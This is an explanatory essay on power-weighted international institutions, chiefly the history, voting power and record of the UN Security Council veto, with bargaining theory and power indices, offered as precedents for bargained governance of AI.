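# Power-weighted international institutions as precedents for bargained AI governance

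## What does it mean to build unequal power into an institution's rules?

A power-weighted institution is an international body whose formal rules give stronger states more say, or lighter duties, than weaker ones. The best-known examples date from the 25 years after 1944. Five states hold a veto in the United Nations Security Council. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the two lending bodies planned at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, a member's votes depend mainly on the size of its economy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepts that five states have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other party.

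Artificial intelligence has drawn new attention to these bodies. Several writers have proposed that if states or other parties must share control of a powerful AI system, each one's say should reflect its power. Much of the evidence on how such arrangements turn out comes from the post-war institutions. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, surveys existing voting rules with a joint AI project in view. It is a rough note, drawn partly from conversations with language models, and is more useful as a description of the rules than as evidence of their effects.

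States argued over votes long before AI. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring dispute in which rich states demand more power because they contribute more money, and poor states reply that all sovereign states are equal.

### Veto, weighted votes and classes of members

A veto is one member's right to block a decision that the others support. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, each of the Security Council's fifteen members has one vote, and any decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes, including those of the permanent five (P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founders granted the veto in 1945 to states whose participation they thought indispensable. It lets a permanent member block a resolution but not pass one, since even all five voting together are four votes short.

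Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually based on how much money they pay in or the size of their economies. This can help a strong member pass decisions as well as block them. At the IMF, most of a member's votes depend on its quota, the sum it subscribes. At the World Bank's main lending arm, votes depend on each member's share of the capital. Both also give every member some basic votes, which together make up about 5 per cent of the total, according to Forethought.

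A two-tier treaty divides its parties into classes with different rights and duties, and it need not involve voting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example, and its inequality lies in what each class of state may possess and must submit to.

Two other rules treat states as formal equals. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, so a majority of small states can outvote the large ones. NATO requires unanimity, which in effect gives every member a veto. Forethought reports that in a set of 266 international organisations founded since the Second World War, around 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. Weighted voting is concentrated in development banks and in bodies that manage trade in a single commodity.

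Raising the threshold for a decision means more members must agree, which slows decisions but leaves fewer members who can be outvoted and exploited. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) judge all the major voting systems unsatisfactory in some way. They blame an intellectual problem more than great-power selfishness, because nobody has found a rule that makes collective decisions efficient and also protects each member's legitimate interests. Weighted voting makes it easier to get powerful states to join but leaves weak ones exposed.

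Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* (2025), point to the right to leave as a reason weak states sign. They examined founding treaties and found exit clauses in 41 per cent of bodies that decide by unanimity, 57 per cent of those with equal votes and majority rule, and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes. They interpret an exit clause as a substitute for a veto, because a state that cannot block a decision can still threaten to leave. The percentages alone do not prove this motive, since many bodies with weighted votes are lenders, which need terms for settling accounts with departing members anyway. There is more direct evidence for the IMF, since an adviser to the US State Department argued at the time that small nations' freedom to withdraw would restrain large nations' use of their votes.

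### Bargaining from the disagreement point

Whether a state signs an agreement, and on what terms, depends on what it would have without one. Economists call this the disagreement point. The standard theory comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which asks what two rational people should expect from a chance to cooperate when each knows the other's preferences and both negotiate equally well.

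Nash required four things of a solution. It should leave no gain for both parties unclaimed. It should not depend on the units in which each party's satisfaction is measured. If the parties would settle on a certain deal, removing other deals that they would have passed over should change nothing. And parties in identical positions should get identical results. Only one rule meets all four: choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If x₁ and x₂ are what the parties receive and d₁ and d₂ what they would have without a deal, the quantity to maximise is

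(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂).

Later theorists dropped the requirement that parties in identical positions fare alike. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, worked out which solutions survive when only that condition goes. They have the same form with an exponent on each gain, as Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, set it out:

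(x₁ − d₁)^α × (x₂ − d₂)^(1 − α),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the first party's bargaining weight. Kalai also showed that these solutions are the ones that arise from ordinary Nash bargaining when the parties are replicated. A weight of 2 to 1 works as though two copies of one party faced a single copy of the other.

Suppose two parties, A and B, must divide 100, and let x be A's part.

| Disagreement payoffs (A, B) | Bargaining weights | Quantity to maximise | Division (A, B) |
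|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | equal | x(100 − x) | 50 and 50 |
| 40 and 0 | equal | (x − 40)(100 − x) | 70 and 30 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 to 1 | x²(100 − x) | about 67 and 33 |

In every row, each party first gets what it would have had without an agreement, and the parties then divide the surplus in proportion to their weights. When A would have had 40 and the other party 0, the surplus is 60, so A gets 40 plus half of 60, or 70.

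The last two rows give similar divisions for different reasons. In one, A does well because it can manage without B. In the other, A would get nothing without an agreement but still gets two thirds, because it has more bargaining power. Anbarci and Sun describe models in which this power comes from patience or from a greater chance of making the proposal. An institution's rules can give a party a greater chance of proposing, but they can't give it a good disagreement payoff, which depends on what the party could do if the institution did not exist.

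An outside option, something a party can do instead of working through the institution, does not always raise the disagreement point. Suppose that both parties get nothing while talks continue, and that A could leave at any time for a deal worth 40. An even split gives A 50, so B can ignore the threat to leave, and the division stays at 50–50. B would have to match the option only if it were worth more than 50, say 60. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested this reasoning in the laboratory and found that it predicted the bargains well compared with the usual practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. However, Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* analyses a seller facing two rival buyers and finds that a wide range of prices can also be an equilibrium. The 70–30 division fits a party that collects its 40 for as long as there is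 no agreement, as a state might if it kept its own programme running.

Nash's first paper also assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, but states can. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to bargains that involve threats. In the example, if A has 40 without a deal and would leave B at minus 20 by acting independently, the surplus grows to 80, each party gains 40, and the division becomes 80 and 20. A gets ten more than in the 70–30 case because B would be worse off without a deal, even though A would be no better off. A would also receive 80 if B's disagreement payoff were 0 and A had twice B's bargaining weight. Someone who sees only the terms of a treaty therefore cannot tell what kind of advantage produced them, or which change in the world would undermine them.

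The model has limits that matter for institutions. With three or more parties, some can strike a deal that excludes the rest, and the two-party formula doesn't account for this. The gains also can't always be divided freely. Nash showed that when money can change hands, equally skilled bargainers end up with equal gains in money. Without money, they may be limited to trading whole goods. In his example, two men barter a handful of goods, and the best available swap gives one a gain of 12 and the other a gain of 5, each measured on his own scale of satisfaction.

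### Vote share and voting power

Bargaining over seats and votes is further complicated because a member's number of votes is a poor guide to its voting power, meaning how often its vote can change the result. Under simple majority rule, a member with 51 per cent of the votes decides every result, so a member with the other 49 per cent has no voting power. Voting power depends on the threshold for passing a decision and on the other members' votes as well as the member's own.

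*Voting power*, an online introduction to the subject, describes a case from the early European Economic Community. West Germany had four votes in the Community's council and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed twelve votes, and every member except Luxembourg held an even number, so Luxembourg had no voting power because its single vote could never determine whether a proposal passed.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, members join a coalition in favour of a proposal one at a time, and the member whose votes first bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal.

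If three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and the threshold is 51, the largest member is pivotal in four of the six orders in which they can line up. Each of the others is pivotal in one, so the member with 49 votes has exactly as much power as the member with 1. If the threshold rises to 85 and the votes stay the same, the two large members need each other and can ignore the third. Their power indices become one half each, and the smallest member's falls to zero.

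The same method shows how far the Security Council's one-member-one-vote rule is from equality. Leaving abstentions aside, an elected member is pivotal only when it comes ninth in the voting order, after all five permanent members and three other elected members. That happens in fewer than two in a thousand possible orders. The ten elected members have a combined power index of about 2 per cent, and the permanent members share the other 98.

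A high threshold can also turn weighted votes into a veto. The IMF settles most matters by simple majority, but as the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains, major decisions need a supermajority of 70 or 85 per cent. When a decision needs 85 per cent, any member with more than 15 per cent of the votes can block it. According to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, the United States has held 16.5 per cent since the last revision of shares took effect in 2016. It would lose its veto if its share fell by two percentage points, though the same drop from a higher share might leave the veto intact.

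The people who design the rules may not foresee such effects. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's Board of Governors, cites a proof by Fischer and Schotter that in any weighted system with seven or more voters, a member can lose votes yet gain power. Under simple majority, this paradox is possible in any system with four or more voters.

Leech's *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002) compares the Shapley-Shubik index with its main rival, the Banzhaf index, which ignores the order of joining and counts the combinations of other members that a given member could turn from losing to winning. When three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and the threshold is 51, the Banzhaf index gives them 60, 20 and 20 per cent, while Shapley-Shubik gives about 67, 17 and 17. Leech computed both indices for shareholders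 in a large sample of British companies, where case studies and expert opinion provide some independent evidence of who is in control, and found that the Banzhaf index matched that evidence much better. The sociologist James Coleman also objected in principle that the Shapley-Shubik index derives from a theory in which the winners divide a fixed prize, whereas most votes decide whether to take a particular action.

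Neither index considers members' preferences. Both treat a coalition of close allies as no more likely than a coalition of enemies, so they measure what the rules make possible and cannot forecast an actual vote. Many bodies also seldom vote. The IMF's Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, looks for consensus. The formal rules still matter there, because members who know how a vote would go have little reason to force one.

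### Legitimacy, stability and outcomes

Legitimacy is one test of how a power-weighted institution has performed, and it has two senses. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make rules, judged by moral standards that philosophers dispute. It has perceived legitimacy if governments or publics believe it has that right, a belief that surveys can measure. The two can differ, since people may accept an unjust institution or reject a fair one.

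Stability means that members stay and the rules last, but one can happen without the other. Even when both hold, a rule may last for decades only because those who benefit from it can block its amendment, while members who dislike it stay because they have no better alternative. Daßler and colleagues find that exit clauses have not made withdrawal more likely. They also warn that as power shifts, declining states increasingly use vetoes and threats of exit to extract concessions or obstruct the institution, although the founders meant these tools to protect the weak.

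The test of outcomes is whether the institution does its stated task, such as keeping the peace, steadying currencies or limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. This is the hardest test to apply because it requires knowing what would have happened without the institution. The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, but they have also had nuclear weapons for nearly all of that time, so it is hard to tell how much the Security Council contributed. Comparing institutions with one another is of limited help because states choose rules to suit the problem. Lenders tend to weight votes, while security bodies tend to require unanimity. If the lenders decide faster, that may be because lending divides their members less than war does.

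The evidence is firmest for single decisions. When a draft Security Council resolution wins nine votes but fails because a permanent member opposed it, the effect of the veto is plain, but what the resolution would have achieved is a matter of judgement.

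## Why did the founders of the United Nations give five states a veto?

Every member had a veto in the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1920 to keep the peace. The founders of the United Nations gave one to only five states, in the Security Council. They believed that too many vetoes had crippled the League, and they also knew that the strongest states had never all been members of the League at the same time.

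### How the League decided

The League of Nations had an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Council, where the great powers were to sit permanently beside a few elected states. Article 5 of the Covenant, its founding treaty, required every member present to agree to a decision of either body unless the treaty provided otherwise. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts as many as 15 possible vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly.

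There were exceptions. A majority could settle procedural matters, including the appointment of committees of inquiry. When the Council reported on a dispute under Article 15, it ignored the votes of the parties. But members brought most disputes under Article 11, a looser provision on threats of war. *Origin and Evolution*, a chapter of the United Nations' first yearbook, reports that the Council always counted the parties' votes under Article 11, so an accused state could block a decision against itself.

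Article 16 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* required members to immediately cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of its promise to try peaceful settlement first. The Council could only recommend what armed forces each member should contribute. In 1921 the Assembly resolved that each state should judge for itself whether a breach had occurred, so sanctions depended less on a vote than on each government's willingness to impose them.

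The United States never joined the League, although President Woodrow Wilson had proposed it. Its critics in the Senate attacked Article 10, a promise to protect every member's territory and independence. An American veto in the Council did not reassure them, because the promise applied without any vote. James reports that 35 of the 49 Republican senators would have accepted the treaty if it included a statement that Congress could require the country to withdraw, but Wilson refused. The treaty won a majority but not the two thirds it needed.

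Other powers did not stay in the League. Germany joined in 1926 and left in 1933, and Japan gave notice the same year. Italy left in 1937. The Soviet Union joined in 1934, but the League expelled it in December 1939 for attacking Finland. The League could do this because Article 16 gave the offender no vote on its own expulsion. Stalin resented the expulsion and, according to James, brought it up later when he insisted on a broad veto.

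### Was the voting rule to blame?

The Japanese army began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. The next month, thirteen Council members voted to call on Japan to withdraw its troops. Japan voted against, and because the case fell under Article 11, its single vote defeated the resolution. China then took the dispute to the Assembly under Article 15, where Japan's vote did not count. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1. Japan walked out and kept Manchuria, and no member imposed sanctions.

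The League's unanimity rule did not stop it from acting when Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. Within days the Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and about fifty states agreed to sanctions. They stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and importing its goods, but they kept selling it oil, and Britain and France left the Suez Canal open to its troopships. Both governments hoped for Italian help against Germany. In December their foreign ministers secretly drafted a plan to give Mussolini much of the country. Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions that summer.

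Writers on the League differ over what went wrong. James lists the universal veto among its weakest features, and Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) blames the unanimity rule for gridlock. F. P. Walters, a former League official whose history James cites, stressed the absence of the United States and doubted that any aggressor would fear a trade embargo while the world's greatest markets stayed open. Ruth Russell's history of the Charter, which James also uses, points to members' weak incentives to resist aggression against other states. The University of Oregon's *Twentieth-Century International Organization* describes a League left to clean up after the great powers.

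Gladwyn Jebb, a British diplomat who helped plan the United Nations, thought the design of the League of Nations was about as good as anyone could make it. He said that no machinery, however perfect, would work until the great powers agreed on essentials, a remark van der Merwe and Hadshar quote in a research note on the Charter.

The two cases mostly support Jebb. Japan's vote mattered in October 1931, but the Assembly's later vote makes it doubtful that a different rule would have saved Manchuria. The rule blocked nothing over Abyssinia, where the two strongest members held back for their own reasons. American absence made an oil embargo less promising, since American companies could have supplied Italy, but it does not explain the secret plan. If Jebb was right, a better voting rule might bring strong states into an organisation and keep them there, but it could not make them act against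 one another.

### From the first drafts to Yalta

US State Department officials, led by the economist Leo Pasvolsky, did most of the early drafting. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that a special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months from early 1942 and sent President Franklin Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943. Sumner Welles, the department's second-ranking official, wanted to spread authority among regional blocs. After Welles was forced out in August 1943, the drafters settled on a single world body. Roosevelt's own idea was that "four policemen", the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, would keep the peace together.

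On 29 December 1943 Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, sent Roosevelt a plan for a small council, an assembly of all members and a court. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe the plan as already containing a great-power veto, but in James's account the veto was only one option. For disputes and the use of force, the drafters offered a choice between a three-quarters vote and the unanimity of the four permanent members. A party to the dispute would abstain in every case. Procedural decisions would need a simple majority, and most others two thirds.

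In August 1944 American, British and Soviet delegates met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. China held separate talks with the Americans and British afterwards, because the Soviet Union was not at war with Japan and did not want to negotiate with Japan's enemy. James stresses that the political leaders of all four powers favoured a veto. They mainly disagreed over whether a permanent member could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. The Americans, British and Chinese said no, but the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any such limit. The published proposals contained only a note that voting in the Security Council was still under consideration.

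Moscow had more to lose from abstaining because it expected to be alone on the Council, while the Americans and British expected to have friends there and could hope to win a vote even when they could not cast one. But support for abstention was also weakening within the American government. In January 1945 Roosevelt told officials that he worried about what would happen if the Council took up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico and Washington had no vote.

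Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the matter at Yalta in February 1945 by splitting the Council's work in two. A party to a dispute would have to abstain while the Council was trying to settle it peacefully. Once the Council turned to sanctions or force, the party could vote, so a permanent member could veto measures against itself. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted this on 7 February. The three leaders were also bargaining over Poland's government, colonial territories and extra Assembly seats for Soviet republics, so the formula alone doesn't show how much each of them valued the veto. James suggests that perhaps nobody wanted the whole package that emerged.

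### What Article 27 lets a permanent member block

The Yalta formula became Article 27 of the Charter. The original Council had eleven members. Any seven could decide a procedural matter, while every other decision needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In 1965 the Council grew to its present fifteen members and the required number of votes rose to nine, but the veto did not change.

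| Decision | Can a permanent member veto it? | May it do so when it is itself a party? |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a dispute on the agenda and discussing it | No | No |
| Investigating a dispute or recommending a settlement | Yes | No, it must abstain |
| Ordering sanctions or the use of force | Yes | Yes |
| Recommending that the Assembly admit, suspend or expel a state | Yes | Yes |

The last row comes from a list that Edward Stettinius, Hull's successor, read out at Yalta, according to *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*. It allows a permanent member to prevent its own expulsion, a power the League's Covenant had not given Stalin.

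The Charter does not define "procedural matter", so the term's meaning has come largely from practice. *Article 27*, a United Nations study of the Council's early years, infers it from the votes. If a proposal passed although a permanent member voted against it, the Council must have treated it as procedural. By that test, no permanent member can veto a decision to set or reorder the agenda, adjourn, or drop an item. Invitations to outsiders were more contentious. In July 1946 the Council voted 9 to 1 to let Canada join a discussion of atomic energy. The Soviet Union cast the one vote against, arguing that the question was not procedural, but the Canadian delegate took a seat at the table.

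The four governments that sponsored the founding conference said that any disagreement over whether a matter was procedural would itself be subject to veto. A permanent member could therefore block a proposal to treat a matter as procedural and then block action on the matter itself, which lawyers call the double veto. James writes that no such vote has arisen since 1959. The Council also narrowed the veto in practice when it came to accept decisions from which a permanent member abstains or is absent, although "concurring votes" seems to require all five permanent members to vote in favour, and at least one early commentator read it that way.

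### The small states at San Francisco

Delegates from some fifty states met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945 to complete the Charter. Many disliked the Yalta formula. The great powers had promised in Moscow in 1943 to create an organisation based on "the sovereign equality of all peace-loving states".

Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition but objected only to a veto over peaceful settlement. He could accept one over the use of force because the great powers would bear the burden of any fighting. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (Forde and Evatt, 1945), a cable home from the Australian delegation, objects that one great power with no part in a dispute could stop the Council from helping to settle it, even if the other ten members and all the parties wanted help. The cable lists fourteen other states that spoke in support, including Canada, Brazil, Mexico,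 Belgium and Egypt. Nine spoke against, the four sponsors and five others.

On 22 May the critics sent the sponsors 23 written questions expressing their doubts. The same day a newspaper report, *Voting Procedure*, stated that the small nations had the will and the votes to deny the great powers a veto over peaceful settlement.

Before the sponsors could answer, they disagreed among themselves about what the veto covered. On 1 June the Soviet delegation claimed that it applied even to discussing a dispute, although the Americans had publicly said it did not. A further cable from Forde and Evatt recorded the fear that a wrong step might drive the Soviet Union out of the conference. Harry Hopkins was already in Moscow as an envoy of Harry Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died in April. On 6 June Hopkins raised the matter with Stalin, who called it insignificant and accepted the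 American view.

In their joint statement the next day, the sponsors pointed out that permanent members of the League's Council had always had a veto, so the Charter gave them no new right. They argued that taking the veto away from the other members would make the Council harder to obstruct. The five also could not act without the votes of two elected members, and any five elected members could block a decision together. The sponsors defended the veto over peaceful settlement on the grounds that an investigation might lead to a recommendation, and then to enforcement if a state ignored it, so a power that might end up having to fight needed a say from the beginning.

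The point about the League was accurate but left out what mattered to the small states, which was losing their own vetoes while the great powers kept theirs. The chain-of-events argument is weaker than it looks, because a great power outvoted on an investigation could still have vetoed enforcement.

The Australian amendment to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 states absent. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, took comfort from the abstainers, several of whom had backed the Australian position in debate. But amendments needed two thirds of the votes cast. If every abstainer had voted in favour, the amendment would have had 25 votes to 20, still short of the 30 it needed.

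Tom Connally, a Democratic senator from Texas, answered critics of the veto for the United States. He told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also report, "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up a copy of the draft and threw the scraps on the table. On another occasion he said the United States could make an alliance with Britain and Russia instead.

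The committee approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 states abstaining. New Zealand abstained, according to *Reflection on New Zealand's Opposition to the Abuse of the UN Veto*, by the country's United Nations association (UNANZ). If all 15 abstainers had voted no, the critics would have had a blocking minority, because 30 votes out of 47 is just under two thirds.

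So the small states could probably have defeated the veto, but they could not have made the great powers join an organisation without one. If the talks had failed, the great powers would have fallen back on Connally's alliance, which was their disagreement point in bargaining terms. States such as Australia and Cuba would then have faced a world run by that alliance, with no assembly in which to object. The threat was believable because the Senate had already kept the United States out of the League of Nations. Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto. It approved the Charter in July by 89 votes to 2.

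### What the smaller states received

The small states' largest gain was a stronger General Assembly. The Dumbarton Oaks draft had given it a limited role in questions of peace and security. The final Charter lets it discuss anything within the organisation's scope (Article 10) and recommend ways to settle any situation likely to harm friendly relations (Article 14), though it cannot make recommendations on a case while the Security Council is dealing with it. The small states thus gained a forum in which they held a majority, but the power to compel stayed with the Council.

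The smaller states won some protection elsewhere in the Charter. The ban on force mentions each state's "territorial integrity or political independence" because several delegations demanded it. New Zealand also wanted all members to promise to resist any aggression together, but its proposal did not get the two-thirds majority it needed. The Charter also requires the Assembly to consider geographical balance as well as contributions to peace when it elects members of the Council.

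The delegates could not agree on a right to leave the United Nations, so they left a withdrawal clause out of the Charter. They instead adopted a declaration that, in exceptional circumstances, the organisation would not force a state to stay. One such circumstance is when an amendment wins the necessary majority but is not ratified, as would happen if a permanent member refused to ratify it. The declaration fits Daßler and colleagues' suggestion that exit can substitute for a veto, although leaving is a poor remedy for a small state that joined for protection.

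### What could have turned out differently

Some veto for the strongest states was almost inevitable. Popular accounts credit it to Stalin, while the journalist Edward Epstein called it mainly an American invention. James credits both countries and quotes the *New York Times* reporter James Reston, who said that no group of nations could withstand a coalition of the Soviet government and the American Senate. In a shorter study, Van der Merwe and Hadshar also conclude that several causes were each enough to produce a veto, but that its details could have been different.

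James argues that the United Nations could have been founded with three veto powers but no fewer, since neither France nor China matched the other powers. The United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia, and Britain wanted France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and as a fellow colonial empire. Roosevelt for a time favoured adding Brazil as a sixth. Before the conference, France signalled that it would not take a permanent seat and considered leading the smaller states instead. It changed its mind partly because, as one French diplomat cabled Paris, a veto could keep the Council from meddling in French affairs.

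The scope of the veto was also negotiable. The clearest evidence is that the Soviet Union twice accepted limits on it without withdrawing. At Yalta it agreed that a party to a dispute would abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, and in June 1945 it agreed that the veto could not block discussion. The great powers could therefore plausibly have accepted Evatt's amendment. His suggestion that it should take three vetoes to defeat a motion had much less chance, because it would have removed the individual safeguard each of them wanted. In 1946 the United States itself proposed an atomic energy authority whose penalties no state could veto.

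It is harder to judge whether the veto could have had an expiry date. Forde and Evatt complained of a "veto in perpetuity", because the five could also block any amendment to the Charter. Several delegations said they would accept the voting rule more readily if a later conference could revise it without the consent of all five. The sponsors did not agree. Yet their own statement had defended the veto on the basis of conditions in 1945, citing what great powers could be expected to accept "in the present condition of the world".

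## What has the Security Council veto prevented, and at what cost?

By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes in public votes, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). These blocked 265 proposals, fewer than the number of vetoes because two or three members sometimes vote against the same proposal.

| Member | On UN membership | On peace and security | Total, 7 April 2026 | Of which since 1990 | Total, end of October 2026 |
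|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 | 42 | 158 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 | 19 | 23 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 60 | 260 | 320 | 88 | 323 |

The last column includes two more votes. In September Russia and China blocked an American plan to keep experts monitoring sanctions on Iran (Lederer 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). On 30 October Russia alone blocked an American draft resolution on Western Sahara, the former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975.

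Published totals of Security Council vetoes often differ by two because some include vetoes of candidates for Secretary-General cast in private meetings. The Soviet Union cast one in 1953 and the United States cast the other in 1996. The official record did not name either country, but both later acknowledged their votes. Security Council Report includes these two vetoes and counts 320 up to the end of 2025. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, leave them out and count 318.

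### Who has used the veto, and when

Until 1965 the veto was mainly a Soviet tool. The United States and its friends could usually win or defeat a vote without using a veto, and Washington cast none. Most of Moscow's 51 vetoes on membership date from 1946 to 1961, when it accused Western states of unfairly keeping out the socialist governments of Eastern Europe. Rejected applicants could apply again, so Moscow vetoed some of them several times. Most of these vetoes only delayed admission. Austria, Finland, Ireland, Italy and Japan had all joined by the end of 1956. Without the membership votes, the Soviet Union and Russia have cast 18 more vetoes than the United States, rather than 62 more.

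As colonies became independent and joined the UN, the majority turned against the West. The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970 and has since used the veto more than any other member, most often on behalf of Israel. Between 1974 and 1981 it joined Britain and France in blocking ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa and argued that punishing it would not end apartheid any sooner. But the Council did impose an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. That embargo and the sanctions imposed on white-ruled Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s were the Council's only two sanctions regimes of the Cold War.

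The permanent members blocked only ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. They then blocked drafts more often, and most of the increase came after civil war broke out in Syria in 2011. They cast 36 vetoes on 30 drafts from 1990 to 2014, and 47 vetoes on 37 drafts in the next ten years. The seven drafts that failed in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986. Britain and France have not used the veto since December 1989, when they helped the United States block a condemnation of its invasion of Panama.

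Relations have worsened less than the rise in vetoes suggests. Sievers and Daws observe that some members have become less willing to hide the Council's divisions, and one way to expose those divisions is to force a vote on a draft that is certain to fail. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that many vetoes come from such tactical struggles, in which one side wants to make the other look bad. That argument is convenient for Russia, which has cast the most vetoes, but it fits what Sievers and Daws describe.

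### How much power a permanent seat carries

The Shapley-Shubik index gives an elected member almost no power, because its vote is decisive only when it joins ninth, behind all five permanent members. It has a 1 in 15 chance of being ninth. The eight members ahead of it could be any of 3,003 possible groups, of which 84 include all five permanent members. Its index is therefore

1/15 × 84/3,003 ≈ 0.0019.

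That leaves about 0.196 for each permanent member, which makes a permanent seat roughly 105 times as powerful as an elected one.

The Banzhaf index, which ignores the order of joining, gives a much smaller ratio. Each permanent member is essential to all 848 winning coalitions and each elected member to 84, a ratio of about ten to one. The elected members' apparent power therefore depends heavily on the choice of index, with a combined share of nearly 17 per cent here compared with 2 per cent when order counts.

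Both calculations assume that every member votes for or against. In practice, a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass without endorsing it, whereas an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Any seven members can block a resolution by withholding their support, so the elected members have a collective veto if seven of them act together.

After vetoing the US draft resolution on Western Sahara, Russia proposed its own, which won three votes, with one against and eleven abstentions. The United States did not need its veto, because the Russian draft was six votes short of the nine required (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

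### Has the veto kept the great powers at peace?

Defenders of the veto can point out that no permanent member has ever left the United Nations, whereas the League of Nations lost four great powers. The Soviet Union did boycott the Council for part of 1950 to protest the Nationalist government in Taiwan keeping China's seat. During the boycott, North Korea invaded South Korea, and the Council called on members to help the South, a decision that a Soviet delegate could have vetoed. The Soviet Union returned in August. Because a permanent member cannot use its veto while absent, it has a reason to stay even when it has a grievance.

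The veto also prevents the Council from ordering sanctions or war against a permanent member. Without it, a majority could have called for force against Russia in 2022, and other states would have had to choose between fighting a nuclear power and ignoring the Council. This danger is smaller than it looked in 1945, because members never gave the Council forces of its own, so it relies on authorising willing states to fight.

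It is much harder to show that the veto, rather than nuclear deterrence, helped prevent a war between great powers, because the five permanent members now have both. The early Cold War provides better evidence because some powers then had only one of these protections and some had neither.

Communist China had neither a veto nor nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1950, when its troops entered the Korean War and fought an American-led UN force. By 1969 it had nuclear weapons but still no UN seat, and its border fighting with the Soviet Union stayed limited. The Soviet Union had a veto but no nuclear weapons until it tested its first bomb in 1949. Its blockade of West Berlin, which began in 1948 and ended before that test, did not lead to war with the United States.

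Deterrence explains China's two cases better than the veto does, because China lacked a veto in both. The veto may have helped in the Berlin case, but so may exhaustion after the Second World War and American reluctance to fight the large Soviet army in Europe. Three cases are too few to settle the matter. They suggest that the veto plays a modest role, closing one route to a great-power war by keeping the Council from starting a campaign against one of the five permanent members. It does not stop those states from attacking others, or each other, without the Council's approval.

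### Syria, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. More than 250,000 people had died in the war by August 2015. No one can say how many of them a united Council would have saved, since some of the drafts would only have condemned the violence. Others would have had definite effects, such as the 2014 draft referring Syria to the International Criminal Court, which Russia and China vetoed. The court could not otherwise investigate because Syria was not a member.

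The veto's effect on aid to Syria is also easier to trace. The Council had allowed UN convoys to enter from neighbouring countries without the Syrian government's consent, but it had to keep renewing this permission. Russia vetoed a renewal in July 2022, and the Council agreed on a replacement within days. After Russia vetoed another renewal in July 2023, the Council did not agree on a replacement, and the UN had to rely on the Syrian government's permission.

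When a mandate has an end date, a veto ends the existing arrangement unless members can agree on something else. This also happened in Western Sahara, where a UN mission had monitored a ceasefire since 1991. A US draft would have replaced it with a political mission and endorsed Moroccan sovereignty, while a Russian draft would have extended it for a year. Both drafts failed, so the mission's mandate ran out on 31 October 2026. The veto was only part of the cause, because the members who abstained on Russia's draft also let the mission end.

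In Ukraine, the veto has protected Russia, a permanent member fighting the war. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in 2014. In 2022 it vetoed one in February deploring its full-scale invasion and another in September on its referendums in occupied regions. In February 2025 it vetoed two European amendments to an American resolution calling for a swift end to the war. One would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. The resolution passed without either amendment. Condemnation by the Council would probably not have stopped the invasion, but the veto also ruled out binding UN sanctions, so governments that wanted sanctions had to impose their own.

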